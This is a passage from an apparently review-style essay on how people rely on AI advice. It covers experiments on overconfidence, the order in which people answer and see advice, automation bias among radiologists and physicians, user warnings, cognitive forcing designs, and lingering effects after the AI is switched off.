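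Møller, Pierri and colleagues (2026), in *Overreliance on AI in Information-seeking from Video Content*, found no rise in confidence like the one in Study 2. Their 917 participants answered questions about YouTube videos, some with an AI assistant that had access to the videos. For one group, the assistant was helpful in the first two rounds and gave wrong answers in the last. Among people who had not watched the relevant part of a video, the helpful assistant raised accuracy by 27 to 35 points and the misleading one lowered it by 29 to 32. Average confidence was around 4.5 out of 5 whether people had the helpful assistant, the misleading one or none. The rise in confidence in the film experiment may therefore occur only with questions that people working alone know they know very little about. In the video experiment, everyone could consult the videos, so people without AI also had some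 reason to feel sure.

### What the experiments can't tell us

The Next Web's *AI advice made people three times less accurate but twice as confident* presents its headline numbers as if they all came from one group of people. The fall in "I don't know" answers from 44% to 3% comes from Study 1b. The fall in accuracy from 27% to 9% is an average of the results without stakes in Studies 2 to 4, and the rise in confidence from 30 to 76 comes from Study 2 alone. The article also says that money raised willingness to admit ignorance from 3% to 8%, but the 3% comes from Study 1b and the 8% from Study 3. Within Study 3, the rise was from 2% to 8%.

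The accuracy figures don't estimate how much harm AI does in everyday use, because the researchers chose both the questions and the model to produce mistakes. On 9 July 2026 they put the same questions to GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6. All three got the question about Monica's vehicle wrong but often got the others right. Under the paper's list of acceptable answers, someone who copied GPT-5.5 every time would have scored five out of six, about three times what people scored alone.

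Participants may also have acted more reasonably than Marcoccia and colleagues suggest. The researchers argue that because the advice was usually wrong, the drop in judgement suspension can't be "sensible delegation to a reliable tool". But participants had little reason to suspect that the model was so bad. To show that participants trusted it too readily, the researchers would need to know how reliable they expected it to be.

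The same doubt applies to the researchers' preferred explanation, that a fluent answer lowers the threshold at which people decide they know enough to respond. The threshold may have stayed the same while people's confidence rose above it. In Study 2, people with AI and money at stake rated their confidence at 73.5 on average, well over the 50% at which answering starts to pay. If they believed those ratings, they were right to answer, and their mistake was being too confident. The researchers acknowledge that they can't yet separate trust in the AI from the effect of fluency or from a reduced sense that a wrong answer would matter.

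They also contrast their results with the older finding that people move only about a third of the way toward advice. Capraro told IBM that the behaviour looked like "outsourcing the judgment altogether". The comparison is weaker than it sounds because the older figure comes from numerical estimates, which can move partway toward advice, and a change from "I don't know" to "a boar" can't be partial.

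All five experiments used the same six questions, and an error could cost a participant at most 10 cents. People may be more willing to say "I don't know" about a drug dose than about a cartoon turtle, with or without AI.

An assistant could also decline to answer. In *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues, 2026), 455 people made eight personal finance decisions with an AI adviser. For about half of them, the adviser showed "No advice available" on two of the eight. Everyone got sound advice on the last two decisions. People who considered themselves financially skilled accepted it 53% of the time if the adviser had sometimes declined to advise and 38% if it never had. Everyone else accepted it slightly less often if the adviser had sometimes declined, 68% against 73%, but that difference may be due to chance. Participants had to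 choose an option every time, so the experiment doesn't show whether an adviser that admits its limits makes people more willing to admit their own.

### What this could mean for a group poll

None of the film experiments involved groups, but the averages give a rough idea of what a poll would look like. This example uses Study 3 without stakes, where both the declined and the correct answers are shares of all six questions. If 100 people like its participants answered a typical question, the count would be roughly as follows.

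| | Right | Wrong | "I don't know" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without AI | 28 | 40 | 32 |
| With AI | 11 | 87 | 2 |

Without AI, a third of the group would give no answer, and anyone counting the votes would have good reason to look the matter up. If the group used AI, the count would show 98 answers and hardly any sign of doubt.

Which answer wins depends on how the wrong votes are distributed, which Marcoccia and colleagues do not report. People guessing alone about the pirate ship might name a dozen different animals, and the 28 correct votes could then easily be the largest block. Wrong answers copied from a model would be spread over far fewer animals. If all 87 people had copied one of the three stored replies, in equal numbers, each wrong animal would get 29 votes and the right answer 11. If everyone had seen the same reply, a single wrong answer could get all 87 votes. The fourth step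 of the conformity argument would work this way, with errors that match because they have one source, but this example rests on an assumption about who copied what.

Losing the "I don't know" answers can itself make a group less accurate. In *Making a Wiser Crowd*, Bennett, Benjamin and colleagues (2018) let some people choose which questions to answer and assigned questions to others. The combined answers were more accurate when people had chosen their questions. People have some idea of what they know, so those who stay silent tend to be those whose answers would have added noise. In the poll with AI, only two people in 100 stay silent.

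If the members all consulted a better model, one that answered five of the six questions correctly, as GPT-5.5 did, they would do far better on those five than they could alone, and losing the "I don't know" answers there would do no harm. On the question about Monica's vehicle, however, nearly all of them might still vote for a wrong answer, and the vote count would look no different from the counts on the other five. This last prediction assumes that people also stop saying "I don't know" when the advice is usually right, which Marcoccia and colleagues say they have not tested.

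## Answering before or after seeing the advice

In the puzzle and film experiments, people could read the model's answer before forming their own. Their readiness to follow a wrong answer therefore doesn't show how they treat advice that contradicts an answer they have already given. In experiments where people answer first, they often make the opposite mistake and give good advice too little weight.

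### The best possible use of advice

*Adaptive yet suboptimal integration of advice in decision-making* (Zonca, Giampino and colleagues, 2026) measured this shortfall against an explicit standard. The 89 participants watched a cloud of dots for half a second and marked the direction in which some of them were drifting together. An answer within 10 degrees of the true direction counted as right. Participants then rated their confidence, saw an artificial adviser's answer and confidence, gave a final answer and learned the true direction.

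Each participant completed 54 trials with each of seven advisers, which the researchers built from the participant's own record. One adviser was 20 percentage points more accurate than the participant, and another was 20 points less accurate. Two were as accurate as the participant, but one was more confident and the other less confident. Two differed in how well their confidence tracked their accuracy from trial to trial. The last matched the participant on all these measures.

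To find the best final answer on each trial, Zonca and colleagues used a Bayesian model, which revises its estimates by the rules of probability as evidence comes in. The model started with no information about how good the participant and the adviser were, and estimated this from the same feedback that the participant saw. On each trial it used both answers and both confidence ratings to calculate the most probable true direction. The optimal weight on advice is the weight that would have led the participant to that direction.

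A simpler case shows the logic. If two judges err independently and without bias, and their typical errors are σ₁ for the participant and σ₂ for the adviser, the weight that minimises expected squared error is

**best weight on advice = σ₁² / (σ₁² + σ₂²)**

When the person and the adviser both typically miss by 20 degrees, the best weight to give the advice is 0.5. If the adviser instead misses by 10 degrees when it is sure and by 30 when it is unsure, the best weight is 0.8 when it is sure and about 0.3 when it is unsure. Someone who always used 0.5 would be roughly right on average, but would give the advice too little weight whenever the adviser was sure and too much whenever it was unsure.

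In the first experiment, 46 people gave the advice an average weight of 0.36. The weight should have been about 0.5, because the advisers were on average as accurate as the participants. Advice still raised accuracy from 42% to 51%. With the more accurate adviser the gain was 16 points, but the Bayesian model would have gained another 12, and participants would have gained another 6 by copying the adviser every time. None of the seven advisers made people less accurate, not even the one that was less accurate than they were.

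Ignorance doesn't fully explain the shortfall. Participants rated the better adviser about 10 points more accurate than themselves, half the true gap, yet still gave its advice a weight below 0.5. In the second experiment, the researchers showed 43 people their own and each adviser's accuracy before they began, but they made the same errors. The University of Milano-Bicocca's *AI gives us access to plenty of advice* (2026) compares this to admitting that an expert usually knows more while insisting that this case is an exception.

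*Algorithm-based advice taking and clinical judgement* (2022) summarises two older explanations from psychology for such discounting. People may anchor on their own first estimate and adjust too little, or they may discount the advice because they know the reasons for their own answer but not the adviser's. The second explanation fits the dot experiment, where advisers gave no reasons, but it may apply less to chatbots, which can give as many reasons as the user wants.

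### ChatGPT compared with human advisers

*Do people rely on ChatGPT more than their peers* (Fu and Hanaki, 2024) reports an experiment at the University of Osaka in which 87 students judged 30 Japanese news articles. People had written some of the articles, the early language model GPT-2 had written others, and the rest began with human text that GPT-2 had continued. Students estimated what percentage of each article a human had written, saw another estimate and answered again. For 45 students, the other estimates came from ChatGPT, running GPT-4, and for the remaining 42 they came from other students.

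Fu and Hanaki ran further sessions with 133 students in 2025, adding advice from linguists and from students who had taken part earlier.

| Adviser | Sessions | Students advised | Mean weight on advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 2023–24 | 45 | 0.592 |
| Students in the same session | 2023–24 | 42 | 0.326 |
| ChatGPT | 2025 | 42 | 0.505 |
| Linguists | 2025 | 44 | 0.551 |
| Students from earlier sessions | 2025 | 47 | 0.322 |

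In the first sessions, students gave ChatGPT's estimates nearly twice the weight they gave one another's, although both missed the truth by about 28 points on average. The students' own first answers missed by 29 or 30. Since the advice was about as accurate as their own answers, a weight near 0.5 would have been sensible for both sources, provided the errors were independent. By that standard, students relied slightly too much on ChatGPT and far too little on each other.

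The students' accuracy rose by about 3 points with advice from ChatGPT and 1.4 with advice from peers. Fu and Hanaki attribute the difference to the quality of ChatGPT's advice. Part of it may simply reflect how much weight the students gave the advice. A second opinion as good as one's own helps most when people weight the two about equally, and the students with ChatGPT came closer to doing so.

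In the 2025 sessions, students gave human specialists slightly more weight than ChatGPT, which suggests that they were treating ChatGPT as a kind of specialist. The sessions also show that social feeling between people in the same room wasn't why students discounted their peers.

The higher of the two weights in the first sessions would leave a crowd with fewer effectively independent judgements. If the same 100 people with independent errors all hear from one equally accurate adviser, and each gives the advice weight w, the correlation between their errors becomes w²/((1 − w)² + w²). At a weight of 0.326 this is 0.19, and the effective number of judgements falls from 100 to about 5. At 0.592 the correlation is 0.68 and the effective number is about 1.5. Advice from peers would leave the effective number above 5, since people would hear from different peers.

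The Osaka sources differed in their advice as well as their names. An earlier experiment, *Taking Advice from ChatGPT* (Zhang, 2023), changed only the label. In it, 118 Berkeley students answered 2,828 multiple-choice questions from 25 academic subjects. They stated their confidence in each option, saw an answer from GPT-3.5 and revised their confidence. Some students read that the answer came from an "AI chatbot" and others from an "expert". The weight given to the advice is the rise in confidence in the recommended option as a share of the largest possible rise, so someone who goes from 40% to 60% gives it a weight of a third.

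Neither the label nor an added written justification made a significant difference, and in most of Zhang's analyses the correctness of the advice didn't either. Students gave about 6 percentage points more weight to advice on topics they were uncomfortable with, and about 5 more for each step up in past chatbot use, though that second estimate was barely significant. The weight also rose by 6 points for every 10 points by which the chatbot's earlier answers should have raised a student's estimate of its accuracy. Zhang concluded that students gave the advice less than half the weight it deserved. GPT-3.5 is long out of date, and so is any estimate of how much students should have trusted it, but the influence of a chatbot's track record doesn't depend on the model.

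Experts reviewing work in their own field can be more critical of an AI's work than of a person's. In *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* (2026), four radiologists gave second readings of mammograms from 220 women after a first reading by either a human or an AI program. The odds that they overturned a wrong first reading were about twice as high when it came from the AI. They may have been warier of AI, or the AI's mistakes may have been easier to see.

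People can also prefer an adviser without following its advice. *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (2026) reports an experiment with 572 people, in which decision-makers chose how much of a possible £97 lottery prize to give to a malaria charity. Some discussed the choice with ChatGPT, some with another person and some with nobody. Participants preferred the AI's advice, but neither kind of conversation changed how much they gave. The choice had no right answer, and the people who got advice had stated a preference before the conversation.

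### Experiments that vary the order

Participants in the studies by Zonca and by Fu and Hanaki always answered before seeing the advice, so the results can't show how answering first affects people. To find out, researchers have to compare people who see the advice at the start with people who see it after answering. Both groups end up with the same evidence and advice, so the order would make no difference if people simply weighed all of it.

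In *Who Goes First?*, a study from before ChatGPT, Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022) had 19 veterinary radiologists check 40 X-rays of dogs for 33 possible findings, such as signs of disease. One group saw an AI program's verdicts from the start. The other recorded a diagnosis first, then saw the verdicts and could revise it.

Radiologists who diagnosed before seeing the AI's advice agreed with it less, whether it was right or wrong, and rarely changed their diagnosis when it disagreed. They also found the AI less useful. The difference between the groups was minimal for findings that could threaten the animal's life. Although the AI was more accurate than the radiologists, the group that saw its advice first did only marginally better, because they also accepted more of its mistakes.

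When answering before seeing the advice lowers agreement with right and wrong advice equally, it improves accuracy on yes-or-no questions only if the person is right in more than half of the disagreements. Suppose a doctor and an AI disagree on 100 yes-or-no findings and the AI is right on 70 of them. If answering first lowers the share of these cases in which the doctor adopts the AI's verdict from 60% to 40%, regardless of who is right, it prevents 6 errors and adds 14. If the doctor is right on 70 instead, it prevents 14 errors and adds 6.

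Radiologists who answered first were less likely to ask for a colleague's opinion when they disagreed with the AI. This is another drawback for groups, because these radiologists kept their independent view but were less inclined to test it against anyone else's. The study had only 19 participants divided between two conditions, though, so a few unusually stubborn radiologists could have influenced the results.

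Fogliato and colleagues review other studies from that period, whose results also differ on the size of the effect. One study found that answering before seeing the advice improved accuracy slightly, another found no difference, and a third found that answering first reduced reliance on wrong advice. The participants in all three were members of the public.

Newer medical studies have not settled which order is better. Fu and Hanaki describe a 2025 study by Yin and colleagues in which physicians did best when AI advice came after their first diagnosis and worst when they had none. *AI Consilium* (2026) cites a 2026 randomised trial by Everett and colleagues in which doctors diagnosed better with AI than with conventional resources whether the AI gave the first opinion or the second, so that result doesn't favour either order.

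In *Human-AI Co-reasoning for Clinical Diagnosis with Evidence-Integrated Language Agent* (2026), accuracy also improved under both workflows. But five junior specialists diagnosed before seeing the AI's advice, while medical residents used the AI throughout, so the comparison mixes the effect of order with that of training.

### Anchoring or reasonable updating

A difference in final answers between the two orders suggests anchoring, but it doesn't show whether people stayed too close to the advice when they saw it first, to their own answer when they gave it first, or both. Someone who sees the AI's verdict first may also examine the evidence, such as an X-ray, less closely and learn less from it. The two groups would then have had different information.

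*Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) shows how easily researchers can mistake updating for anchoring. Pathologists assessed tissue samples, saw an AI's estimates and then revised their own, giving the AI's estimates an average weight of 0.51. They moved toward the AI's estimates whether this improved or worsened their answers, and moved further under time pressure. The paper calls this an anchoring effect. But a weight of 0.51 is about right when an adviser is as accurate as the person being advised, and pathologists who can't tell which estimates are wrong will move toward the wrong ones too. The effect of time pressure could also be reasonable, because rushed pathologists have less reason to trust their own assessments.

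A cleaner test changes something that carries no information about the right answer. *Can incorrect artificial intelligence (AI) results impact radiologists*, a 2023 pilot study of chest X-ray reading, varied whether radiologists believed the AI's results would be deleted or kept in the patient's file. Wrong results misled them less when they believed the results would be deleted, even though whether a hospital keeps a result has no bearing on whether the patient has cancer. The radiologists were presumably thinking about how a recorded disagreement with the AI would look later, which is closer to normative influence than to anchoring.

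Zonca ran a similar test with two advisers whose confidence had been altered. People gave more weight to an adviser that was more confident on average but no more accurate. A 20-point rise in average confidence increased the weight by about 0.06, almost exactly as much as a 20-point rise in accuracy did. According to the Bayesian model, accuracy should have mattered about three times as much as it did, and average confidence should have mattered less than it did.

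Asking people why they changed their answers can also help. *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence* (2026) followed radiology residents who reassessed their own mammogram readings after seeing an AI's output. When they changed the standard rating of how suspicious an image looked, they sometimes said that the AI had pointed out something they had missed, and sometimes that they trusted it more than themselves. When they changed only their confidence, trust was the main reason. Residents who noticed something they had missed learned from the AI, but those who became more confident without seeing anything new may only have been reassured.

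*Augmentation or erosion?* reviews a study by Dratsch and colleagues in which deliberately wrong suggestions lowered the accuracy of even very experienced mammogram readers from 82% to 46%. The readers did not know which suggestions were wrong, so some of that fall may reflect reasonable trust in a program that had been right on the first ten cases, rather than anchoring. The strictest test of anchoring would give people advice they knew to be random, but none of these experiments did that.

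### Making people think first

Requiring users to answer before they see the advice is one version of what designers call a cognitive forcing function, a feature that interrupts automatic acceptance and makes people reason for themselves. Other versions show the advice only on request or make the user wait for it.

*AI Watchdog* (2026), a review of this research, says that in one-off decisions, forcing reduces acceptance of wrong recommendations more reliably than explanations do. It also reports that three forcing designs did not reduce bias from AI recommendations when 373 people judged psychiatric patients' risk of violence. People with a low need for cognition, meaning those who dislike effortful thinking, benefited least, which is discouraging because they are the people forcing is supposed to help.

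Showing advice only on request seems to be a particularly weak way to protect independent judgement, because people in the puzzle and film experiments who had to ask for advice often asked and then followed it.

Evidence conflicts on whether answering before seeing the AI's advice takes longer. Fogliato and colleagues found, to their surprise, that recording a diagnosis first did not slow radiologists down, though they note that earlier forcing designs had taken people longer. *From Evidence to Decision* (2024) cites evidence that people decide faster and feel more confident when they see the AI's advice first. Radiologists have to read the image anyway, so writing down a diagnosis adds little work. Someone who opens a chatbot to avoid working out an answer would lose most of the time they had hoped to save if they had to answer first.

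People also tend to dislike cognitive forcing. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) cites an experiment by Buçinca and colleagues in which participants often found the designs that best reduced over-reliance frustrating or cumbersome. Companies that sell assistants therefore have little reason to add such features, and users will probably turn them off if they can.

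Requiring people to answer before they see the advice might help most when the advice leaves something out. Colombatto, Rintel and Tankelevitch (2025), in *Metacognition and Confidence Dynamics in Advice Taking from Generative AI*, asked people to plan events such as a camping trip, with advice from GPT-4 on the same screen. The researchers had deleted one key step from each piece of advice. People who relied on it wrote more detailed plans but tended to miss that step. In the second of two experiments, 300 people were randomly assigned to receive advice or not, and receiving it raised their confidence in both the AI and themselves. Listing their own steps first would have given people something to compare the advice with, though Colombatto and colleagues did not test this.

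A member's first answer is valuable to a group even if that member later abandons it. If members write down their answers before consulting a model, the group can count those answers separately and see how much the model changed them. The group can't recover these initial answers from people who saw the model's answer first.

### Explanations and stated confidence

An explanation can make wrong advice more persuasive, even though it gives people something to check. *AI Watchdog* describes five experiments with 731 people in which explanations reduced over-reliance only when checking them took less effort than solving the task alone. It also cites research in which people accepted fewer wrong answers when they saw partial AI solutions than when they saw no explanation, and fewer still when they saw complete solutions.

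An explanation that is easy to check, however, helps only people who check it. Shaw and Nave's chatbot explained its wrong answers, which were easy to check, but most people who consulted it still followed them.

The chest X-ray pilot had more success with a simple visual aid, a box the AI drew around the region it marked as suspicious. Radiologists did better with the box whether the AI was right or wrong. The box shows experts where to look but leaves the judgement to them. However, *AI Consilium* cites a study by Jabbour and colleagues in which biased AI recommendations made clinicians less accurate and visual explanations did not remove the harm.

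Explanations can also change which answer people anchor on. *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-making* (2025) had people predict sale prices, then revise their answers after seeing an AI's prediction. They stayed closer to their own first answer when they saw no explanation, but tended to finish closer to the AI's when they were shown SHAP, a common method that shows how much each input raised or lowered the AI's prediction. Seeing this breakdown may make the prediction look well founded even when the AI has left out something important.

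In Zhang's experiment, written justifications did not increase the average weight students gave to advice, but students who received them were better at telling right advice from wrong. The average can stay the same despite this improvement if people give more weight to good advice and correspondingly less to bad advice.

Stated confidence is useful only if it varies with accuracy. Zonca's participants gave too much weight to an adviser's general level of confidence and too little to its confidence on the current trial. This was nearly the opposite of what they should have done, because an adviser that always sounds sure doesn't help people decide when to trust it. Many chatbots write in the same assured tone whether they are right or wrong, which is the kind of confidence these participants overvalued.

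### How people can trust a model too much and too little

Shaw and Nave's participants accepted about 80% of the wrong answers they received when they asked for advice, while Zonca's participants gave good advisers too little weight. These results are compatible because the same person can accept too much bad advice and reject too much good advice. Suppose someone follows a model 80% of the time when they disagree with it, and can't tell when it is right. In those cases, they will accept 80% of its wrong answers and reject 20% of its right ones. If they become more sceptical and follow it half the time, they will accept 50% of its wrong answers and reject 50% of its right ones. They can reduce both errors only by learning to tell good advice from bad.

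People might ask a chatbot about a puzzle only when they have no answer of their own. Zonca's participants, by contrast, had seen the dots themselves and had to commit to an answer before they saw any advice.

*AI, Take the Wheel* observed both errors among the same people. In 24 quiz matches, 23 expert players worked with 16 AI agents. The players made 387 decisions about whether to delegate a question to an AI without seeing its answer, and 1,440 about whether to adopt an answer they could see. The decision to delegate depends on what a player expects of the AI in general. A player who sees the answer can judge it directly, but may also be swayed by it.

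The teams did better than either the humans or the AI agents alone. Players missed 3.7% of their opportunities to benefit from a correct suggestion, and the AI misled them in 1.5% of cases. Both rates are much lower than in the puzzle experiments, probably in part because these players knew the subject well and had chosen to compete in it.

The players did much worse when an AI suggestion matched a wrong answer they had already reached, failing to use a correct suggestion 60.7% of the time. Answering first would not have prevented this, because they already had an answer and the AI confirmed it. When a player and an AI disagreed, the AI's stated confidence was barely better than chance at indicating whether the AI was right.

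## Trained users, warnings and judgement after the assistant is removed

The quiz players rarely followed a wrong suggestion, probably in part because they knew their subject. Experiments with doctors test more directly whether expertise helps people reject wrong suggestions, because several compare beginners with specialists on cases where the AI is wrong.

### Doctors who receive wrong advice

Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, gave their deliberately wrong suggestions to both very experienced and less experienced mammogram readers. *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* describes a similar comparison, in which nine readers judged 20 brain scans with and without an AI. On some scans, the AI marked a harmless feature as an aneurysm, a bulge in a blood vessel.

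| Readers' experience | Mammograms rated correctly, right advice | Mammograms rated correctly, wrong advice | Brain scans rated unremarkable, no AI | The same scans, with a false alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Little | 80% | 20% | 63% | 23% |
| Moderate | 81% | 25% | 60% | 47% |
| Extensive | 82% | 46% | 63% | 63% |

The three groups of mammogram readers were almost equally accurate when the advice was correct, but when it was wrong, the most experienced readers got more than twice as many right as the least experienced. False alarms on the brain scans had no visible effect on the most experienced readers, though each figure for those scans comes from only 30 readings.

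*The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* reports a similar result. Among 20 radiology residents, misleading estimates nearly halved the early-stage residents' accuracy on images of cancers. Residents who had completed a breast-imaging rotation were about as accurate with misleading estimates as with correct ones. Even when the AI was right, the early-stage residents rated cancers correctly only 44% of the time, so they may have lacked skill as well as confidence.

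Knowledge presumably protects doctors by helping them form their own answer to compare with the AI's, but they have to look at the evidence to do that. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* reports an eye-tracking study in which radiologists' median sensitivity, the share of cancers they found, fell from 71% to 39% when the AI missed the cancer. They looked at those cancers less often and for less time, which gave them less chance to use what they knew.

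In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) studied how 46 dermatology physicians from 21 countries coped with mistakes that an AI made on its own, rather than planted errors like those above. Each physician answered 16 questions alone, then saw a language model's answer with links to medical sources and could revise their own. Accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%.

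The model contradicted a correct first answer 48 times, and the physicians abandoned their answer in 17 of those cases, an over-reliance rate of 35%. In the 171 cases where they were wrong and the model was right, they failed to adopt its answer 36% of the time. These counts imply that the model was right about 87.5% of the time and that the physicians would have scored about five points higher by copying every answer. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a trial in which doctors with access to GPT-4 scored 16 points lower on diagnostic reasoning than the model alone, 76% against 92%. Doctors without access scored 74%.

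Chanda and colleagues also asked the physicians whether the linked sources supported the model's answer. When the model was wrong and the physicians saw no support for its answer, they kept 23 of their 25 correct answers. When they thought a source supported the wrong answer, they kept only 8 of 23. Trusting answers that seemed well supported was generally sensible, because the model was right on 93% of the questions where most raters found support and on 66% of the others. But the physicians' own ratings defined these groups, and a physician already inclined to agree with the model may have read its sources more generously.

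AI assistance harms experts' judgement less when the AI is seldom wrong. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) describes a trial in which the program gave a wrong prediction in 120 of 5,264 observations. Pathologists made an error by adopting the wrong prediction in 12 of these, which is 10% of the observations in which the program was wrong and 0.2% of all observations.

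### Telling people that AI makes mistakes

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 trial with 44 physicians in Pakistan who had completed 20 hours of training on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. For half of the physicians, the researchers had inserted errors into three of the six recommendations. About 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

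Physicians given error-free recommendations scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, while those given recommendations of which half contained errors scored 73.3%. The difference understates the effect of a wrong recommendation because the second group's score includes cases where the recommendation was right. If the errors affected only the cases they appeared in, they lowered scores on those cases by about 23 points.

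The trial had no group without AI, so some of that difference may come from help that the second group missed rather than harm from the errors. It also had no untrained group, so it can't show whether the training helped. A simulated diagnostic study of 223 health professionals did include a baseline, and according to *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, wrong recommendations pushed accuracy significantly below it.

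Vicente and Matute (2026), in *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, tested much shorter warnings in three preregistered experiments. The first experiment had 175 university students, and the other two had 198 and 243 adults from Prolific, an online recruitment platform. The researchers did not recruit clinicians, although the task had a medical setting.

Participants imagined that they were clinicians diagnosing an invented disease called Lindsay syndrome. Each tissue sample was a picture of dark and light cells, and the patient had the disease if most of the cells were the colour specified in the instructions. After some practice, participants classified 60 samples with the AI's label, positive or negative, shown above each one. The researchers then told them that the AI was off, and they classified another 25 without it.

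The AI was simulated and biased. It labelled 50 of the 60 samples correctly and mislabelled the ten with one particular mix of cells. In the first experiment, these had 40% dark cells and 60% light ones, and in the other two the proportions were reversed. Participants knew the rule, so they could discover the error by looking at the picture.

In the first experiment, one group read that "20% of the recommendations made by the AI are wrong", another read that 80% were correct, and a third received no information about accuracy. The second and third experiments used a more general warning that AI could help reduce human error but was "not infallible", and that it could be biased and give wrong recommendations. The unwarned groups read only that AI could help reduce human error. The third experiment added a group that read the warning but never received help from the AI.

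The table shows how often people misclassified the type of sample that the AI got wrong. The figures for the second experiment are averages of two subgroups of equal size.

| Experiment | Group | Errors in the first 60 samples | Errors in the last 25, AI off |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | No accuracy information | 29% | 19% |
| 1 | Told 80% correct | 20% | 13% |
| 1 | Told 20% wrong | 13% | 7% |
| 2 | No warning | 30% | 28% |
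| 2 | General warning | 17% | 14% |
| 3 | No warning | 35% | 24% |
| 3 | General warning | 32% | 15% |
| 3 | General warning, never had AI | 4% | 6% |

Vicente and Matute recommend stating an AI's error rate instead of its accuracy, but their evidence is weak. The "20% wrong" and "80% correct" groups did not differ significantly at any stage. The "20% wrong" group did better than the group with no information, though the difference was significant only in the second half of the assisted phase.

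People may also know roughly how often an AI is wrong without noticing when it is wrong. After the task, the group with no information estimated the AI's error rate at 22%, close to the true 17%, yet it followed the AI's wrong labels more often than any other group.

The general warning nearly halved the errors in the second experiment. In the third, which repeated the second, it made almost no difference while the AI was on. Warned people with the AI made eight times as many errors as people who never had it, on a task that required no medical knowledge. Individuals also differed widely. Among the unwarned people in the third experiment, the standard deviation was 39 points around a mean of 35%. That is possible only if some people followed most of the wrong labels and many others, who would be the dissenters in a group, followed few or none.

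A warning could also make people reject good advice. Vicente and Matute's warnings hardly changed how people classified the samples that the AI labelled correctly. But people could classify those samples well without help, so the experiments could not have revealed much of a loss. Vicente and Matute cite work by Gaba and colleagues in which a warning about bias made people less likely to trust a fair model.

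A general warning gives people a reason to check an AI's answers but doesn't identify which ones need checking. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports a trial of a more specific warning. The 72 physicians, all trained in AI, worked through six cases and could consult ChatGPT-5.1's recommendations, three of which contained planted errors. Some physicians also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and, for each case, an accuracy rating with a coloured traffic light. They scored 7.6 points higher than the rest (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). Because they saw both kinds of information, the trial can't show which one helped.

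The ratings for each case were averages from three other language models, so these physicians were checking one AI's output against that of several others. Planted errors probably make this method look more effective than it is, because nothing in particular would lead other models to share a mistake that researchers wrote. They may well share the mistakes a model makes on its own, since Spiro found that errors are highly correlated between different companies' models, and the light could then be green for a wrong answer.

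### After the AI is switched off

Using an AI can harm people's later unaided judgement in at least three ways. They may lose a skill they had, absorb the AI's errors, or miss the practice that would have made them better. To detect lost skill, researchers need unaided scores from before and after a period of AI use, and a comparison group that worked without AI over the same period. People who have absorbed the AI's errors should make mistakes on the same cases as the AI, and in the same direction. Someone who has only missed practice may score as well as before but worse than people who kept working alone.

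Vicente and Matute's third experiment was well suited to detecting whether people had absorbed the AI's bias. Once the AI was off, the unwarned group still misclassified 24% of the samples that the AI used to get wrong, compared with 6% for people who had never used it. They made far fewer errors on the other samples, and a general loss of skill would not explain that difference. People who had used the AI also followed its bias more often on new samples with equal numbers of dark and light cells, where the classification rule gave no answer.

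Vicente and Matute conclude that the warning reduced this carry-over, because the unwarned group made significantly more errors than the people who never had the AI, while the warned group did not. But that doesn't show that the warned and unwarned groups differed from each other, and a direct comparison found no significant difference. Some benefit is still plausible, because warned people also made fewer errors with the AI off in the second experiment. A warning did not significantly change how people classified the evenly mixed samples in either of the first two experiments.

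Absorbed bias matters to the conformity argument because it can correlate people's errors even when nobody is using a model. If a committee's members have all learned from the same biased assistant, banning it from the meeting won't make their judgements independent again. The experiment's whole task took about 13 minutes, so it can't show how long such a bias would last. Lasting influence can also be beneficial. In a cancer-diagnosis experiment, people kept their gains after researchers withdrew the AI.

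*Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation* (Rani, Danry and colleagues, 2025) reports on 67 adults in the United States and Britain who judged whether news headlines with images were real or fake, in sessions at weeks 0, 2 and 4. In each session, participants first judged four items alone. They then judged the same items again after discussing them with a chatbot built on GPT-4o, which could search the web and tried to persuade them of the right answer. Finally, they judged new items alone.

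While people had the chatbot, it raised their accuracy on the discussed items by about 21 points on average, and people who had been wrong changed their answer in 81% of conversations. The researchers had already removed the six items that the system misclassified, so the study provides little evidence about how people respond when the chatbot is wrong. It was also poorly suited to detecting whether people absorb a chatbot's bias, because the chatbot had no systematic error on these items for people to copy.

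Unaided accuracy on the new items at the end of the session was 15.3 points lower in week 4 than in week 0. The week 0 accuracy was measured just after people's first conversations with the chatbot, although MIT News' *The consequences of relying on AI for accurate news* describes the decline as "compared to before the study started". Accuracy at the start of each session, before people used the chatbot again, is the better measure of lasting skill. It fell by 6.8 points over the month, with a 95% confidence interval from a loss of 15.3 points to a gain of 1.7, so the data are compatible with both a substantial loss of skill and no loss.

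Rani and colleagues mention that the larger drop at the end of sessions may mean that people stopped trying once they had relied on the chatbot, or that they were tired. The drop came almost entirely from fake items. If people had become more inclined to call everything real, they should have done better on the real items, but their accuracy on those stayed about the same.

All participants used the chatbot and the study had only 49 items, so it can't separate the chatbot's effect from boredom with the task or from differences in difficulty between items. It also can't establish whether people missed useful practice. They did not get better at judging news on their own, but perhaps nobody would have improved over three sessions, even without the chatbot.

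Rani and colleagues classed 18 of the 67 participants as "progressive learners", who began sceptical and later said that the AI had taught them how to spot false information. The measured decline is an average over all participants, so these 18 may not have got worse, but the sample as a whole did not show the improvement they described. The grouping is also loose, since the researchers quote one participant's remark about having been "fairly passive" as an example of both growing scepticism and growing dependence.

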